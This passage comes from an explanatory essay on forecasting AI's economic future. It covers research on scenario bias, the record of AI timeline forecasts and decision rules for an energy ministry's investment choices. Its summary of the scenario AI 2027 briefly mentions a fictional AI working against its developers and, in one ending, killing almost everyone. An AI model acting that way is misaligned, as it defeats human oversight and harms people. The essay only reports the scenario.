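(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 = 36%.

She should lower it by 44 points. If she makes 59% of that change, like the foxes, she ends up at 54%. If she makes 19% of it, like the hedgehogs, she ends up at 72% and still thinks a boom is very likely, even though a bust is now more probable by her own figures.

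CXO Advisory's summary of *Expert Political Judgment* lists three excuses that experts often gave for wrong forecasts: they had only got the timing wrong, the predicted event had nearly happened, or they had been unlucky. Any of these may be true, and "only the timing" is an especially natural excuse for a forecast about AI. But to use it honestly, an expert would have to make the same allowance for rivals whose forecasts failed. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Foxes did this less, according to Collins.

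These findings are correlations, so they don't show that reading a second scenario will make a hedgehog forecast like a fox. Foxes may differ from hedgehogs in other ways that make them more accurate. Tetlock thinks hedgehogs are still useful, because they build detailed causal models and raise questions that foxes can use. A ministry could sensibly consult two hedgehogs who disagree, if someone else estimates the probabilities.

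### Explaining a second outcome

A simple remedy is to make people consider the opposite result. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in 1984 with the death-penalty studies. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which didn't help. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and these students no longer favoured the study that supported their own view.

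Hirt and Markman found that the alternative people consider doesn't have to be the opposite outcome. They had 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division of the 1993 season, most of which was still to be played. Some fans then imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explained why. Others did the same and then explained how a different team could have finished first. Everyone then estimated the Expos' chances.

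| What the fans explained | Average probability that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win for the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's own choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a second winner removed most or all of the effect, except when that winner was the Marlins, a team in its first season. Fans who had not explained any team's win ranked the Marlins far below the other teams. Likewise, writing a bust scenario that planners consider absurd will probably do little to reduce their bias toward the boom. It may even make them more certain of the boom, because they will feel they have considered both sides.

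The remedy may work mainly by interrupting people's commitment to one scenario. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, students explained a win for one team and then a bigger win for the same team. Their judgments also returned to normal, although they had heard nothing in favour of the opponent. Hirt and Markman think that a second explanation makes people realise the result is less predictable than they had thought, and that they then consider further possibilities unprompted. The firefighter experiment supports this, since students who had explained two relationships were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had.

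"Normal" doesn't mean accurate, however. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance but ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher on average. If they thought the Phillies' chances were at least as good, no more than 8% was left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible winners. They had probably overestimated the Expos before anyone asked them to explain anything. (The Phillies won the division.)

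### Trials of scenario planning

Researchers have also tested exercises that are closer to what planners do. The results are mixed.

Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students usually gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. People's ranges are typically too narrow, so this is probably an improvement, though wider isn't always better. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another. The detail that makes a story too convincing can also make people take a neglected future seriously. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made people less sensitive to whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses, and improved their decisions.

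Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had experts in the field judge long-term investments in transport infrastructure. The experts did not reliably become less confident after using scenarios. After a single scenario, they mostly thought better of an investment if it was useful in that scenario and worse of it if it wasn't. After several scenarios, however, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. Chermack and colleagues (2026), who include Schoemaker and Phadnis, state that a small set of scenarios can help compensate for overconfidence. This evidence supports that claim better for students than for experts.

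In experiments, Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries including Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and estimate how likely each possibility was. Afterwards, some experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Foxes made this error more than hedgehogs, apparently because they were more easily persuaded by each scenario.

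Scaling the probabilities down so that they add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one of the energy ministry's analysts initially thinks a boom is 40% likely and a bust 60% likely. She then writes one boom scenario and three bust scenarios, and judges the boom 40% likely and the three busts 30%, 30% and 40% likely. The total is 140%. If she divides everything by 1.4, the boom falls to 29%. It loses 11 points only because she wrote more scenarios about the bust, not because she learned anything about AI.

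A short lesson may prevent the worst of this. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training that took about an hour. In the first year there were two kinds:

- *Scenario training* taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up correctly, question their assumptions, look for the main causes, and work out a best and a worst case.
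- *Probability training* taught them to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past, and to average different forecasts and use statistical models.

Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds improved accuracy by around 10%. The measure was the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between the forecasts and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32. A 10% improvement lowers her score to 0.288, about the score of someone who is 83% confident and right 83% of the time. The gain is modest, but it took only an hour's work.

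The result gives only limited support to scenarios, because the volunteers who had scenario training were answering narrow questions, mostly about events within a year, and their training included explicit instructions to avoid the error that Tetlock's experts had made. The project later merged the two courses. Kokotajlo reports that when forecasters noted which of the combined principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with better forecasts. For an AI bust, a comparison class might be past investment booms of similar size, and the base rate would be the share of them that ended in a crash.

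### From students to planners

The evidence is strongest for the basic effects. Psychologists have reproduced the Linda result many times, the effect of explaining an outcome appears in many kinds of task, and Guess and Coppock closely reproduced the biased ratings from 1979. Later research has not supported the claim that mixed evidence usually polarises people. There have been few trials of complete scenario exercises, and they differ so much that they hardly count as replications of one another.

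Many of the participants were students, but the results for the forecasters in Istanbul and the physicians suggest that detail also misleads professionals. Knowledge offered more protection against the effect of explaining an outcome. Among the fans who explained a win for the Expos, those who knew more about baseball gave lower probabilities (the correlation was −0.41). But nobody has comparable knowledge of transformative AI, which lacks baseball's complete statistics and yearly champions.

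Unlike students in an experiment, planners have jobs and budgets that depend on the answer. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre kept its traditional role. They still considered several scenarios, but chose ones that matched their views. Chermack and colleagues summarise this case from a study led by a NASA insider, who also reports that the rejected ideas later influenced the centre's partnerships.

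None of these experiments involved forecasts about AI. Kokotajlo made the same point about the Good Judgment Project's research in 2019, though he thought its lessons were general enough to follow anyway. Researchers could easily test the effect directly by asking one group of AI forecasters for the probability that AI companies' revenue will halve in 2028, and another for the probability that a blockade of Taiwan will cut off the supply of chips *and* revenue will halve, then checking whether the second group gives higher probabilities.

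### Keeping stories and probabilities apart

The evidence favours using scenarios to find possibilities and test plans, and estimating probabilities separately. For the energy ministry, this mostly affects the order of the work. Before anyone writes a scenario, each analyst privately estimates the chance that data centres will need more than 10 gigawatts in 2035. She starts from a base rate and checks that her figures for "more" and "not more" add up to 100%. The analysts then write the scenarios and answer the same question again. An analyst whose estimate has risen from 40% to 60% should be able to name what she learned, such as a cause she had overlooked. If she can't, 40% is probably the better estimate.

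Each analyst should also work on both the boom and the bust. Separate boom and bust teams would each spend months explaining a single outcome, which is the condition that produced overconfidence in the experiments. In the experiments that reduced it, the same person explained both outcomes. The analysts also have to find the bust believable. If they don't, they should look for a better one before concluding that a boom is certain.

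The ministry can guard against biased reading by having its analysts read a study's methods and rate its quality before they see the results. This is stricter than asking them to imagine the opposite result, and it takes very few resources.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure but not the whole, and it might leave the analysts as confident as before. Phadnis and colleagues' results suggest that the scenarios could still be useful if they make a flexible plan more attractive, such as securing the land and permits first.

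## How confident forecasts about AI have fared

People have made confident forecasts about AI since the 1950s. The best-known failures are promises that AI would do something by a certain year. But forecasters who expected AI to stay weak have also been badly wrong, so a planner who learned only from the broken promises would give too much weight to a bust.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from it.

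Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record number, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

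This defence has some merit, since AI matches radiologists at some image tasks and radiologists also do much other work. But he was giving advice about careers, and a country that followed it would have trained no radiologists for nine years.

More recently, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves that claim open. Aschenbrenner also expected secret algorithms to give American companies a durable lead. The review marks this as wrong, because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only about three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price.

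### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how AI would do on several tests by mid-2025. It later checked what probabilities they had given to the actual results.

| What AI achieved | AI experts gave it | Superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
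| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting record, underestimated it more than the experts did. But the four errors aren't independent, because a forecaster who failed to foresee that AI would learn to reason through long problems was likely to be wrong about all four outcomes.

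Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had made the same mistake. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", according to the AI Futures Project, and he moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

Forecasters can also overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another in the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for 2025 by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software bugs, to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

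### Claims that progress had stalled

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, took this as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. A month later OpenAI announced o3, which the company said solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

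The same thing happened after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better. But METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, later estimated that Anthropic's own index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports this figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, even though he is sceptical of fast timelines.

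The claim that AI had stalled may have been right about the size of training runs. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If so, one way of improving AI had slowed, but developers made progress by other means. It was wrong to conclude from that slowdown that the whole technology had stalled.

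### What happens in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in *AI 2027*, described how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research:

- *2025.* AI agents appear. They are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, while specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work.
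- *2026.* OpenBrain's AI makes its research on algorithms faster, by a factor of 1.9 at the end of the year. The company's annual revenue reaches $55 billion.
- *2027.* AI takes over coding in March, then research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. China steals one of the models, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a safer design, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The writers added the second ending later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

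Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting had gone well. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that someone who missed its publication date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in 2021.

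### The title year and the authors' medians

Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timelines and the government's role. For the date, they used the mode. The medians below are the AI Futures Project's estimates of when AI will beat top experts at virtually everything.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
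|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the drafting of AI 2027 began. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors kept the title, and it was November 2025 before they added a note to the scenario's opening page saying that their medians had been somewhat later than 2027.

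Newspapers confused the authors' modes with their medians and the authors with each other. When the AI Futures Project released a new model, its website showed results for Lifland's assumptions by default, and *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others attributed those results to Kokotajlo. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved about two and a half years later since publication, but the newspapers' comparisons didn't measure that change.

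### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. These are some of the items they checked:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
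| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario did well, so the authors averaged by category, which lowered the grade to 58–66%.

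They also used the grade to make a new forecast. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence between about January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 21/0.65 = 32 months to 33/0.65 = 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, their forecast was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

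The pace has since risen. By July 2026, more data suggested a pace of about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August put it at 70–90%.

Even a perfect grade for *AI 2027*'s 2025 predictions would be little evidence for its 2027 ones. One reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a massive jump, and that getting the first right doesn't imply the second. This seems right, because Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, would predict many of the same things for 2025. The grade can show that the forecasters follow the industry closely, but it hardly tests their claim about what happens once AI does AI research.

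### Later, then earlier

To follow the authors' revisions in 2026, one has to keep three milestones apart. Each requires more than the one before.

| Milestone | What it requires | Revision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 in August. In November all the authors thought it likely in 2027. |
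| AI that dominates top experts | AI is better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. | In November the authors gave 35–65% before 2028. |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which shifted the forecast for the automated coder by about a year and a half. Its "mid-2028" is two and a half years earlier than the January median of December 2030, but that gap does not measure the change because the two dates are for different milestones.

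The November revision was much bigger. METR, which had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, concluded that the company was making progress roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

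If METR is right, the people newspapers had treated as alarmists gave the correct outcome a very low probability, as FRI's superforecasters did.

The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Several simple extrapolations serve as checks on it. Extending recent gains in AI's "research taste" (its ability to choose good experiments) in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that programmers report gives mid-2028. None of these methods provides independent evidence that the trends will continue.

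### How strong the new evidence is

Anthropic blacked out the most important data in METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could help competitors and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 times, which would have changed little, and 3 times.

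Researchers' own impressions are also a poor guide. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be just as bad at judging how much they help. Naam adds that, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

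On METR's benchmark, the best AI of early 2026 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about four hours. Naam's main evidence comes from real work inside OpenAI and Google, where he finds the same success rate only for tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now be doing tasks that take months, which Naam considers more than 100 times too long.

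Some of this gap comes from measurement. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. The remaining gap matters less if AI is improving exponentially. A factor of 100 is about seven doublings, so AI would close it in 28 months if task length doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that from June to October 2026. Four months is a short period, and he adjusted the OpenAI figures himself, but if the slow growth continues, the new dates will be far too early.

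In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his AI blog, Zvi says people should have updated their views months ago, but he thinks some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that date allows, or if it fails when 2027 passes without such an AI.

### Does a vivid scenario mislead?

Critics of *AI 2027* say its detailed story made one early date seem much more probable than its authors thought it was. Psychological research on vivid stories supports this criticism, as does the press coverage. A table of probabilities would have misled fewer people, but very few would have read it.

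The authors reply that details expose their views to criticism. For example, the writer of the newsletter Second Thoughts wrote that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in the comments that the number was low mainly because they had overestimated the boost at the start, in April 2025, and that its growth since then was close to what they had expected. The writer corrected his post. The correction did not affect his other point, that AI revenue is very high for so young a technology but low for one as capable as the benchmarks suggest.

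Criticism also changed the authors' views. They paid $500 to a critic who had found mistakes in their timelines model, though they rejected his main conclusions. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Those corrections were possible because the model was more specific than a vague statement that AI will soon change everything.

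In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project also argues that most AI policy proposals fail once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. *AI 2040* is itself a scenario, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, but it is mainly a recommendation. The group believes that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Readers who take 2040 for a forecast will therefore think the group expects such AI later than it does, which is the opposite of the mistake readers made with *AI 2027*.

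The charge and the reply can both be true because they concern different readers. A few dozen specialists checked the model, while a much larger audience remembered the year in the title. Putting the median forecasts next to the title from the beginning could have prevented much of the damage, and the story would have remained just as open to criticism.

### When a named year passes

Ord writes in Forethought that academics may hope people will read a forecast year as a median, but most people read it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some critics to treat *AI 2027* this way, and to dismiss both its authors and other people who worry about AI. If transformative AI didn't arrive until 2035, those people might have lost much of their influence by then.

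Until November 2026, the authors had a good answer to such critics, because they had never given 2027 more than even odds. Now they think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year, and if it doesn't, their forecast will have been wrong. But the forecast assumes no pause in AI development, and they are also calling for one. If governments or companies agree to a pause, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right, and the public may still conclude that the danger was imaginary.

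Vague warnings are less risky for the people who make them. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. Because he could mean 5% or 40%, nobody will be able to score his forecast if nothing happens, but many people will remember the warning.

Commentators seem to lose less credibility for wrongly predicting an AI bust than for wrongly predicting AI's success. In August 2024, during a sharp fall in share prices, Marcus wrote that the AI bubble would collapse within days or weeks. Fourteen months later OpenAI was worth $500 billion, and journalists still quote him regularly. Critics of AI can say they were early, because a crash could still come. Hinton's defence was similar, but he had named a profession and a number of years, so people can check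 his forecast by counting radiologists.

The consequences are much worse for someone who has staked other people's money on a bust. Tony Dye, who ran the investment firm Phillips & Drew, warned throughout the late 1990s that shares were overpriced and kept his clients out of technology companies. Many clients left, and he lost his job in early 2000, within weeks of the start of the crash that proved him right. The penalty may therefore depend more on whether forecasters named a date and who lost money by listening than on whether they predicted a boom or a bust. No study seems to have systematically compared failed predictions of booms with failed predictions of busts.

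### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, and the semiconductor industry later used this pace as the baseline for its shared plans. A company that made chip-printing machines had to have its next machine ready on schedule, because its customers would need it and its rivals would have one. Since everyone planned for the same date, they often met it.

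Optimistic AI forecasts may work in a similar way by attracting money and researchers, and pessimistic ones may drive them away. But if current methods can't produce transformative AI, optimism won't change that, and the extra spending it brings will make the later losses bigger.

A scenario can have effects even when its writers deny that it is a forecast. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an imaginary report from June 2028. In it, AI has taken so many office jobs that US unemployment is above 10%, and share prices have fallen by more than a third. On the next trading day, American share prices dropped, including those of several companies named in the story, such as DoorDash and American Express. Investors also received news about tariffs and a new Anthropic tool that day, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Citrini. Its report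 contained little new information about AI, which suggests that some investors reacted to the story itself, or to how they thought others would react.

A lasting fall like this could help bring about the crisis in the story, because companies with low share prices find it harder to raise money and may cut jobs. A frightening forecast can also prevent what it describes. *AI 2027* was partly meant to do this, and if governments take it seriously and act, its "race" ending will become less likely. Counting hits and misses would then score a successful warning as a miss.

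### What the record can show

The cases above are not a random sample. People repeat Hinton's remark because it was wrong and he is famous, and hardly anyone collects the cautious forecasts that turned out right. These cases therefore show that predictions of boom or bust sometimes fail, but not how often.

A complete record of forecasts is more informative than selected examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones. The forecasts have no stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The report also chooses the questions and grades its own predictions.

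Forecasters have no track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. Accuracy on short-term questions may not help identify the better long-term forecasts either, since FRI found no clear link between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and how much danger they expected from AI in the long run.

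A single outcome also rarely shows which of two probability estimates was better. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, that will be consistent with either a 6% or a 30% chance.

Whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 will also be only partial evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose an official trusts two hypothetical forecasters equally, one who gives it a 60% chance and one who gives it 10%, and nobody slows AI down. If it arrives, her trust in the first should rise from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86%. If it doesn't, her trust in the first should fall to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) = 31%, because the first gave that outcome a 40% chance and the second gave it 90%. She would be wrong to stop listening to the first forecaster in January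 2028 if it hasn't arrived, though many people probably will.

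## Choosing a plan that holds up in both scenarios

The energy ministry has to decide now, even though forecasters may keep disagreeing about AI for years. It can compare its plans without knowing which forecaster is right, as long as it can estimate how each plan would turn out in a boom and in a bust.

Suppose it has three plans. It can commit to a boom by ordering all 20 gigawatts at once. It can commit to a bust by ordering 2 gigawatts and selling the spare land. Or it can build in stages by ordering 2 gigawatts and paying to hold land, permits and places in the turbine makers' queues for the rest. The table shows each plan's net benefit to the country in invented points. Regret, which Shell's planners also measured, is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for that scenario. Building in stages has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30 in a boom and 30 − (−5) = 35 in a bust.

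| Plan | Payoff in a boom | Payoff in a bust | Regret in a boom | Regret in a bust | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to boom | 100 | −60 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Commit to bust | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Build in stages | 70 | −5 | 30 | 35 | 35 |

### Three rules for choosing

A planner can safely discard a plan if another one does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. None of the ministry's three plans can be discarded this way. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining plans, but no single best way. Three common rules lead to different choices among the ministry's plans.

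A cautious minister may choose the plan with the best worst case, a rule known as maximin. The plans' worst results are −60, 0 and −5, so she chooses the one with 0, which commits her to preparing for a bust.

She may prefer to use minimax regret, a rule that picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret. She would then build in stages, because that plan's maximum regret is 35, compared with 90 and 100 for the other two.

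If she is willing to use a probability, she can choose the plan with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability of a boom. The expected payoffs are:

- Commit to boom: 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60
- Commit to bust: 0p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 30p
- Build in stages: 70p − 5(1 − p) = 75p − 5

Building in stages beats committing to a bust when 75p − 5 is more than 30 − 30p, which means p is above 35/105, or about 33%. It beats committing to a boom when 75p − 5 is more than 160p − 60, which means p is below 55/85, or about 65%. She should therefore build in stages if p is between 33% and 65%, commit to a bust if it is lower, and commit to a boom if it is higher. At the analysts' 40%, building in stages is worth 25 points, committing to a bust 18, and committing to a boom 4.

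So the minister only needs to know whether the probability is below 33%, between 33% and 65%, or above 65%. If her advisers say 40% and 60%, their disagreement doesn't affect her choice, but if they say 30% and 40%, they have to settle it because their estimates fall on different sides of the 33% threshold.

Maximin is often too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the economy and the climate. It can also lead to strange choices. Suppose a boom would cause a global gas shortage that lowers the country's payoff by 200 points whatever the ministry builds. The three plans' payoffs in a boom fall to −100, −200 and −130, which are now also their worst results. A minister who follows maximin switches from committing to a bust to committing to a boom because of a loss she can't influence.

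The regrets stay the same, because the best plan loses the 200 points too. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that maximin ranks plans by their worst outcome, while minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall from the best outcome achievable in the same scenario.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as one reason why planners of energy and flood defences like the regret rule. Another is that the rule needs no probabilities. A public authority's decision can enrich one company and ruin another, so it helps to have a clear procedure that protects the authority from accusations of favouritism. They also simulated random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three plans. Choosing by regret led to average costs only about 4% lower than choosing by the worst case.

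Anderson and Zachary describe an intermediate method for planners who can agree only on a range of probabilities, which is to judge each plan by its worst expected result anywhere in that range. Suppose the ministry's advisers agree that the chance of a boom is between 20% and 60%. Building in stages then has the smallest worst-case expected regret, at 34, compared with 60 for committing to a bust and 72 for committing to a boom. But if the minister uses payoffs instead of regrets, committing to a bust is slightly ahead, with a lowest expected payoff of 12, compared with 10 for building in stages and −28 for committing to a boom. With a range this wide, she still has to decide how cautious to be.

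### A flaw in the regret rule

An adviser now suggests a fourth plan, which is to build nothing and sell AI shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so she profits if the price falls and loses if it rises. The plan would lose 100 in a boom and gain 120 in a bust.

| Plan | Payoff in a boom | Payoff in a bust | Regret in a boom | Regret in a bust | Largest regret |
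|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to boom | 100 | −60 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Commit to bust | 0 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Build in stages | 70 | −5 | 30 | 125 | 125 |
| Sell short | −100 | 120 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The best possible payoff in a bust has risen from 30 to 120, which adds 90 points to the regret of every other plan in that scenario. Committing to a bust is now the plan with the smallest maximum regret, so the minister would switch to it from building in stages, even though neither of those plans has changed and the rule ranks the short sale last.

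The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Charles Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that this is not a good reason to reject the rule, since someone who follows it can still avoid any plan that another plan clearly beats. His reply is fair but limited. Committing to a bust is a defensible plan with or without the short sale.

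A more practical worry for a public authority is that someone will manipulate the list. Anderson and Zachary point out that when a planner chooses among projects from several firms, one firm could submit a second project that it knows will lose, to make a rival's project look worse. They also note that a planner who uses the rule to compare options in pairs can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

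Expected value doesn't have this flaw, since adding a plan never changes the order of the others. But at the analysts' 40% estimate, it would favour the short sale itself, with 32 points against 25 for building in stages. The ministry should therefore decide which plans are acceptable before it calculates anything. If an energy ministry should not bet against shares, the short sale should not be on the list under either rule.

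*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a list that is harder to manipulate. It takes 100 versions of a model of the economy and the climate, works out the best policy for each, and picks from those 100 policies the one with the smallest maximum regret. It uses probabilities for the uncertainty within each version but doesn't assign a probability to each version being right.

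Avoiding probabilities also has a drawback. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners use the regret rule to choose a single number, such as how many gigawatts to build, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planners have written. Whoever decides how extreme the boom and bust scenarios are may then influence the plan as much as someone who assigns their probabilities.

### When commitment is right

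A minister who is confident enough of either a boom or a bust should commit to it. If she puts the chance of a boom at 80%, committing to a boom is worth 68 points, compared with 55 for building in stages. If she puts it at 20%, committing to a bust is worth 24 points, compared with 10 for building in stages. Given the poor record of confident forecasts about AI, she should question an 80% estimate before acting on it. If the true figure is 60%, building in stages is slightly better than committing to a boom, at 40 points to 36.

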